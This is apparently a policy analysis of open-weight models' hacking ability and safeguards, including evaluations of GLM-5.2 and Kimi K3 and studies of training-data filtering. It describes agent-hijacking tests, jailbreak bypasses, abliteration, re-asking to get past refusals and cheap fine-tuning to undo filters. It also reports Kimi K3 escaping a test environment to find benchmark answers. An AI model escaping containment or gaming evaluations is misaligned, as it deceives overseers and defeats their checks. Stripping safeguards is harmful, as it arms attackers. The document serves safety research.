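*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits of open weights. People can host a model privately, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can also do safety work that requires the weights, as one of AISI's teams does.

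There is strong evidence that open weights help research, since most of the research uses that Miller and colleagues identified require them. For example, CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without going through Z.ai's service. But outsiders without the training data can't always establish why a model behaves strangely.

Privacy is also a well-supported benefit, since both hobbyists and companies give it as a reason for running their own models. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that it matters particularly to security teams, who may want help with logs or vulnerability reports that can't easily leave their internal systems. Even a very critical commentary on Chinese models, published on the policy site Just Security, accepts that running them on American hardware protects users from some of the risks.

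The claim that open weights prevent a few companies from gaining too much power is harder to assess. Competition between hosts does limit what any one of them can charge. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Even at 4 bits each, they would take up

2,800 × 4 / 8 = 1,400 gigabytes

Kimi K3 needs more memory than seventeen 80-gigabyte processors provide. Anyone may download it, but few can run it, and fewer could train a competitor. Open release spreads control over how people use a model much more widely than control over who can build one.

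The main drawback, as AISI points out, is that a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Refusals are the main safeguard left, and thousands of uncensored derivatives show that people can remove them. One common method is abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. There is much less evidence about how much harm the resulting models have caused.

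Harm can also begin without a malicious user. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot can't check whether other people's copies of K3 behave the same way.

### GLM-5.2's abilities

CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. At hacking, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI also compared it with newer American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations:

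| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
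| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score above 90% in science and mathematics, so those tests no longer distinguish them well. The gap is much wider on PortBench, one of CAISI's private tests. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as significantly below Opus 4.6 on a private software test of its own, although Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

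Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These more favorable results are compatible with CAISI's, because finding a flaw is a different skill from turning it into a working attack. A model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them should be relatively more useful to defenders, although a skilled attacker could develop the attack by hand.

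### GLM-5.2's safeguards

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking. CAISI ran it as an office assistant with access to simulated emails, calendars and documents, and planted instructions in them. For each model, CAISI first selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tried those on new cases. GLM-5.2 never carried out the attacker's task in these cases. CAISI also used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open models, but fewer than the American closed models.

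The tailored attacks covered only one attacker task and one way of planting instructions, so CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open models. The closed models also had their developers' filters switched on, which may explain part of their lead. Still, GLM-5.2 did much better than the DeepSeek agents that CAISI easily hijacked in 2025. Its robustness may also be unusual for an open model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models behaved worst as autonomous agents.

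GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. Public jailbreaks didn't help much and often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack with no malicious purpose stated.

The refusals therefore seem to depend on the stated purpose, which a criminal can leave out. A stricter model would also refuse the security teams that Mistral is trying to attract. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this partly by requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of such work. Registration lets a provider tell a security company from a stranger even when both type the same words. Z.ai can require users of its own service to register, but not people who have downloaded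 the weights.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate, so the results don't show how useful the answers would have been.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's own refusals in place for all these tests, so it warns that the results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

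### The results Z.ai didn't report

Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or other safeguards, whereas OpenAI had published safeguard results for gpt-oss. Z.ai must have known about the subject, because it is one of the two organisations for which Tse and colleagues wrote their risk framework for open weights.

The omission affected buyers as well as governments. A company that wanted an agent to read its email would have had good reason to care about GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. But CAISI (2026) published its summary on 17 July, a month after the release, so early users could have learned of this strength only by testing for it. It probably drew few people to the model at launch. Z.ai may not have measured it, or may not have expected the result to attract customers. Either would suggest that the company didn't consider safeguards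 an important selling point.

Z.ai disclosed more about the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. It published scores on two hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench, and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. It also delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

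### Kimi K3 in a simulated network

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier assessment had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so small differences on this test don't mean much. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, an attack that can run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average.

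The other main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

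Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

On a real network, however, every failed attempt might alert someone. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also built in a route to the final target, and the testers gave the model initial access to the network. The steps aren't equal units of work, as TechInformed notes, so 17 out of 32 doesn't mean Kimi K3 was halfway to finishing. AISI and CAISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

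Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting any of this, which may matter as much for marginal risk as the scores do. The testers used the closed models with their system-level safeguards off. The public can't do that, but anyone with Kimi K3's weights can run it without such safeguards and without asking permission.

Kimi K3's size still protects against some attackers, because most people who want to use it will have to rent it from a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts. A smaller model gives less of this protection. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters would take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so three 80-gigabyte processors could run it. Two models with the same hacking score can therefore pose quite different marginal risks.

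### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model whose results an open model matches, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, it estimated the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The July estimate came from simulated networks like the one Kimi K3 attacked and from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require an expert. AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, and reported the results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

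| Open model | Type of test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | New simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

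The range of 4 to 7 months makes DeepSeek V4 Pro look better than it is. On the 32-step network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

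In July it wasn't clear that the lag would stay this short. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and no open model had matched them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now matched Mythos 5 on three networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same as open models have become more capable. The lag was about five months, counting from Moonshot's publication of the weights in November.

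The lag in general ability is similar, at four to eight months in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on outside data. By October 2026 it was smaller on at least one measure, Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 among the models listed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Benchmark scores may overstate how close the models are in practice. Import AI found Kimi K3 somewhat brittle despite its exceptionally strong results.

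Open models have also made hacking attempts cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. V4 Pro sometimes refused, and the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

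### What a shorter lag changes

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every four months. The share still open after a lag of L months is then

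share = 0.5^(L/4)

With a lag of 8 months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, 25% of the flaws remain when the open model arrives. With a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of its range for July 2026, 39% remain. Attackers would have about 50% more flaws to exploit, even though the open model is no more capable than if it had arrived ten weeks later. Only the direction of this effect is reliable, because the real pace of repairs is unknown and some systems never get updates.

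A developer could answer that withholding its own model would barely help. Moonshot planned to publish the more capable Kimi K3 within six weeks of GLM-5.2's release, so if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 closed, attackers would have waited at most six weeks for a better model. By this reasoning, GLM-5.2's marginal risk was small. But Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in risk add up, and open models went from the level of Opus 4.6 to that of Mythos 5 in about five months.

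The reasoning is sound for one developer that can't influence the others, but it is a poor guide for governments, which could try to lengthen the lag for everyone. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 lengthened the lag by only about a tenth of AISI's July estimate.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Moonshot argues that open weights improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including neglected old systems, as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports. There is some evidence that open-weight models can do this. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

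Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. In an opinion article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, Wei (2026) cites a recent attack on Hugging Face to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer. One incident isn't enough to establish whether open or closed models help defenders more often.

The vulnerabilities that Z.ai found are stronger evidence of the model's ability than of the benefits of publishing its weights, because Z.ai found them before it released the weights. Anthropic got a similar benefit without publishing weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that trusted defenders who were given access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, such a programme reaches only the organisations that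 the developer selects. Those are unlikely to include volunteer software projects or small hospitals, which open weights could help most.

After finding a flaw, defenders also have to write a repair and get everyone who uses the software to install it. An attacker needs only one valuable target that hasn't installed the repair. If both sides get the same model on the same day, the attacker can probably benefit from it sooner. Defenders gain more over the long run if they repair flaws faster than new software introduces them.

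Low uptake of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would also reduce their benefits more than their risks, because defenders benefit in proportion to how many of them use a model, while a single skilled criminal group can do a great deal of damage with one download. There is little public data on how widely the two models are used, though Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* describes Chinese open models in general as increasingly popular.

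The latest evidence on GLM-5.3 supports both sides. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the researchers also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a problem for any user, including a defender.

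To keep the benefits of open weights while limiting what attackers gain, Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. It said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. The model still solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3.

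## Training-data filtering: a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning, and its cost to users

Many people choose open-weight models so they can fine-tune them, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. Developers who remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking, hope to avoid this problem, because refusals matter less if the model never learned how to do the dangerous thing.

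### How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that people had already adapted and published on Hugging Face, eight adapted from Llama 3.2 1B and four from Qwen3 1.7B. They compared these with the official chat models on 15 benchmarks scored from 0 to 100.

| Average change in score (higher is better) | Llama relatives | Qwen relatives |
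|---|---|---|
| Not helping with harmful requests | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Not helping with cyberattacks | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −9.5 | −9.2 |

The averages overstate the accidental loss of safeguards. One of the eight Llama models is the base model, which never had refusal training, and people deliberately made some of the others less safe. Without the base model, the Llama group's average loss on harmful requests is 3.1 points.

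Individual models varied much more than the averages suggest. Sushi-Coder, a programming model based on Qwen, lost 13.5 points on harmful requests and 15.8 on cyberattacks. A Llama model adapted for calling outside tools lost 5.7 points on harmful requests, while another Llama model, Vikhr-Instruct, gained 6.2. A Llama model whose maker used abliteration to remove its refusals lost only 1.9 points, so small differences on this test probably don't mean much.

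Refusals may be fragile because refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, according to earlier research that Han and Takahashi cite. They also built a small patch that strengthens refusals without further training. It raised the Llama group's score on harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than the group had lost. The patch could help a company restore its safeguards, but someone who doesn't want them can leave it off.

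### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first version August 2025). O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, with and without text about biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used fairly harmless knowledge of viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous information.

Their filter had two stages:

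1. A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents, and a simple program searched the training data for them. More than 90% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further checks.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each was about the unwanted subject. It could keep a leaflet that told people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, even though "pathogens" was on the list.

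The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training a model. Filtering the whole dataset took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a strong filter and a weak one. In the main phase of training, both removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. In the final phase, which used higher-quality text, the strong filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36% of documents, while the weak one used the classifier and removed 4.96%. Both filters therefore removed a lot of harmless text along with the target material.

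Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which trains it so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal processing. They also tested a version strengthened with simulated attacks.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. It is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

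The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original test. On the version with separate ratings, the filtered models scored about 25%, the same as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the models with circuit breaking. Filtering did not measurably reduce performance in common-sense reasoning or in subjects other than biology.

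O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the scientific papers behind the test, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, and they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. In this test, filtering therefore prevented the safeguard from being lost by accident.

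### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Refusal training makes a model decline dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in it, so an attacker can undo the training with a few examples. If the developer filters that knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to train the model on the missing facts, and examples about one virus won't teach it much about another.

According to research that Casper and colleagues cite, models learn most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Filtering has to happen in that phase to be fully effective, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model.

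The same reasoning explains why filtering works poorly against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but not to be rude, so removing toxic text doesn't remove its ability to be rude. Some models trained without toxic text were even easier to manipulate, perhaps because they hadn't learned to recognise such text.

### When the information is in the prompt

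A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and reason. An agent that can search the web could find such information by itself.

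Circuit breaking did better here. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. But no model resisted when the researchers first fine-tuned it and then gave it the abstract.

At the time, O'Brien and colleagues considered this weakness less serious because an attacker with a search tool could read the same pages without a model. O'Brien (2026) now argues that this reasoning suited the chatbots of 2025 but not agents that can work for days, and that filtering alone is insufficient for open weights. O'Brien also worries that the earlier paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering.

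### The price of undoing a filter

The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran was long by the standards of earlier research, but it was cheap. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the model had processed in training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about 10 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor:

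10 hours × $5 an hour = $50

They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That estimate may be somewhat low, since the attack narrowed the gap with the unfiltered model without closing it. It also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text is the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

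Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering where data are easier to get. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, removing all viral proteins from the training data, and measured how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. At the largest size, filtering clearly worsened predictions for viral proteins and left those for other proteins almost unchanged.

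But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. The filter's effect was also uneven, which a developer who checked only the average would have missed. Most of the loss in predicting mutations was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none in the family that includes influenza.

### Larger models and finer filters

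Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text, because a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to stop models from learning medicine while letting them learn biology. Medicine stood in for weapons knowledge because even their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was too small to show any ability with real weapons.

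Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Filtering was less impressive at resisting fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared it with unlearning, which tries to scramble a model's knowledge of a subject after training. In the largest models, reversing token filtering took 13 times as much text as reversing unlearning, but reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found over safeguards added after training, though the two studies used different subjects, attacks and measures.

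### Training methods that resist tampering

Some researchers try to make fine-tuning itself harder. Before filtering was introduced, even the best of these methods failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues did not test one well-known method, TAR, because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. They found that combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either alone.

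Glarou and Jaggi (2026) describe a newer approach in *DETER* that works during pretraining. They remove medical documents from the training data, then use some of them to make the model worse at medicine. Normal training steps adjust the weights to make the next word of a text more predictable. After every 50 normal steps, Glarou and Jaggi take one step on medical text that makes the next word less predictable.

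They measured the damage by how improbable each model found the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model. Higher numbers mean worse performance. They also counted how much text from PubMed, a database of medical research, an attacker needed to make the model as good as the unfiltered one at predicting such text. These are the results for models with about 1 billion parameters:

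| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

The attack took about 20 times as long against DETER as against document filtering, and DETER's advantage grew with model size. DETER also harmed the model's biology performance less than token filtering or unlearning did.

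All four attacks were still very short. An attacker could undo document filtering with 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, although 305 million tokens hadn't fully undone it in O'Brien and colleagues' larger models. Part of this difference probably comes from how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, without learning enough medicine to answer exam questions. Even after a longer attack, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, but no worse than models with token filtering.

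Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model. The largest text models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, about 0.25% as many as Kimi K3.

### Whether a model can work out what was left out

A reader of O'Brien's announcement of the original results objected that a capable model might reconstruct the missing knowledge. A model that didn't know the word "bomb" could still use physics and chemistry to design a compact device that releases a lot of energy at once. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the science as well, or make the model worse at reasoning.

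The experiments give some support to both sides. As Maiwald and colleagues made their models larger, the filtered ones got better at predicting mutations in viral proteins they had never seen, so they must have learned something relevant from other proteins. But they improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models, so the gap widened. Rathi and Radford found a widening gap in medicine too. These results are evidence against the objection for small models, which are poor at reasoning. We can infer little from them about a model that can spend hours working on a problem, and O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to fail as models improve.

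Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a full-scale test. Moonshot compared it with a similar version that had no measures to reduce its hacking ability. That version solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The measures doubled the failure rate, but the model kept most of its hacking ability.

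General programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, may explain much of the remaining ability. The filtering may also have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien considers the result weak and says one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of using filtering to look safer than it is.

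### What filtering costs users

A safeguard could make a model less attractive by lowering its general performance, making it refuse harmless requests, or making it harder to adapt.

Filtering does little harm to performance outside the filtered subject and related ones. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated subjects, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's tests, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot didn't publish the unrestricted version's score on that test, so a small loss is possible. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to reduce performance more. The models that Han and Takahashi tested had lost about 9 points in knowledge and reasoning, but people still published them.

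Biologists are the main exception. Glarou and Jaggi found that document filtering meant to remove medicine did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine. Rathi and Radford found only a slight loss in biology on exam questions. A filter for weapons-related biology could be narrower than one for all of medicine, but vaccine researchers need to know much of what it would remove. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers still don't know which training texts produce which abilities, so developers who want to be safe will tend to remove too much.

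Filtering doesn't cause over-refusal by itself, because it doesn't teach the model to refuse anything. But some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave confident nonsense about medicine, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such answers can be worse for users than a refusal, because users who are refused at least know to look elsewhere.

A developer could add refusal training to prevent such answers, but how well this works depends on how the training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than the model trained on unfiltered data. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so combining document filtering with refusal training could make over-refusal worse.

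Filtering also leaves a model easy to adapt. A company can fine-tune a filtered model to sort complaints or write code without weakening the safeguard, whereas the same fine-tuning might weaken trained refusals. A vaccine laboratory with the right papers can teach the model the biology left out of its training data, probably for less than $100 in computing.

That is also the method's main weakness, because an attacker can do the same. Methods such as DETER make it harder for both, but at the scale tested so far, the extra two million tokens would be a minor expense for a laboratory or a determined attacker.

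A developer could instead produce two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can delete those weights before publishing the model and keep the complete version for trusted users. A biologist would then have to apply for access to the complete version, and could no longer run it privately or modify it freely.

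These drawbacks seem small enough that a filtered model can still become popular. OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, and people downloaded the model in very large numbers. But filtering gives most users no direct benefit, so companies that release models can't expect customers to choose a model because of it.

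## Whether one developer's safeguards become the norm for others

Safeguards that don't attract customers could still do a lot of good if other developers copied them. OpenAI hoped for something like this when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It called its testing a step forward in "setting new safety standards for open-weight models", published the method, and offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems. It also promised to publish a set of tests based on their findings.

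A popular model's safeguards become a norm if other developers adopt similar ones that they wouldn't otherwise have adopted. This could happen by four routes:

| Route | How the safeguards would spread | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | People build on the model's weights or add its guard model to their products | Derivatives refuse roughly what the original refused, and many products run the guard model |
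| Imitation | Other developers copy the methods | Later releases report tests that earlier ones lacked |
| Buyers' expectations | Customers start to ask for the safeguards | Well-documented models gain users, and developers disclose more each year |
| Regulation | Governments turn the practice into a rule | Developers change when the rule takes effect, even without a commercial reason |

Developers may also adopt the same safeguard independently because they all face the same new danger, so timing alone can't prove that one copied another.

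### What derivatives inherit

A derivative of a chat model starts with its parent's refusals, and most people leave them in place. Uncensored copies made up only about 3% of Qwen derivatives in early 2026, and the Llama derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested had lost about 3 points out of 100 on harmful requests. Alibaba's decisions about refusals therefore probably reach more derivatives than any other company's, except where people start from a base model that has no refusals.

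Safeguards pass from one developer to another more by inheritance than as a norm. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen to sort complaints inherits its refusals without deciding anything about them, and would inherit weak ones just as readily. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, the models' biases and vulnerabilities to attack spread too. People who build on DeepSeek's models, for example, may inherit the models' vulnerability to hijacking.

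Written restrictions carry over to derivative models less reliably than refusals do. Tse and colleagues cite research that found people who upload derivatives don't reliably keep the original model's limits on use. This fits the drift towards more permissive licences that Laufer and colleagues found. Sometimes two sets of terms apply at once. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that DeepSeek's distilled models come with both the MIT licence and the terms of whichever model DeepSeek fine-tuned. A user who reads only the MIT licence could miss Meta's restrictions on a version built from Llama.

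### Guard models

Guard models are the safeguard that has most clearly become common among developers of open models. Meta publishes Llama Guard and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard. Casper and colleagues also list Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard.

The customer writes a set of rules and gives them to gpt-oss-safeguard along with a piece of text. The model classifies whether the text breaks the rules and can explain the result. A video game forum, for example, could allow talk of killing but ban advice on cheating. OpenAI offers the model in the same two sizes as gpt-oss, under the same Apache 2.0 licence, and recommends the smaller one where speed matters.

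Developers have a commercial reason to publish guard models. These models let customers enforce their own rules without making the main model less useful to anyone who doesn't want the filter. That probably explains the spread of guard models better than a wish to follow Meta or OpenAI.

It is much less clear how many people use safety filters such as Llama Guard. A download count would have the usual faults and wouldn't show whether anyone left the filter switched on. McKinsey found that organisations were adding guardrails but did not identify which ones.

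Safety tools also take work to use. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a November 2024 meeting of more than 45 specialists, describes tools that duplicate each other and often don't work together, which raises the cost of deploying an open model safely.

### Whether other developers copied OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's most distinctive step was to fine-tune gpt-oss for harm before releasing it. Casper and colleagues read documentation from ten organisations with popular open models, covering each one's most downloaded model of 2025, as of that October. Only OpenAI reported testing a model that it had fine-tuned for harm. Six of the ten mentioned making the training data safer, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies after release.

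This shows how unusual OpenAI's test was, but not whether anyone copied it. Nearly all of the other models came out before gpt-oss, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 followed it by only about two weeks. Releases from 2026 are a better test:

| Developer and model | Safety work it disclosed | Tests after fine-tuning for harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Filtered data, refusal tests, outside review | Yes |
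| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | None of the measures that Casper and colleagues looked for | Not mentioned |
| Google, Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Safer training data, briefly | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (April 2025) | Safer training data, briefly | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | None of the measures that Casper and colleagues looked for | Not mentioned |
| Nvidia, Nemotron Nano 2 (August 2025) | Safer training data, one paragraph | Not mentioned |
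| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | No safeguard results | Not reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Two hacking benchmarks, staged release | Unclear |
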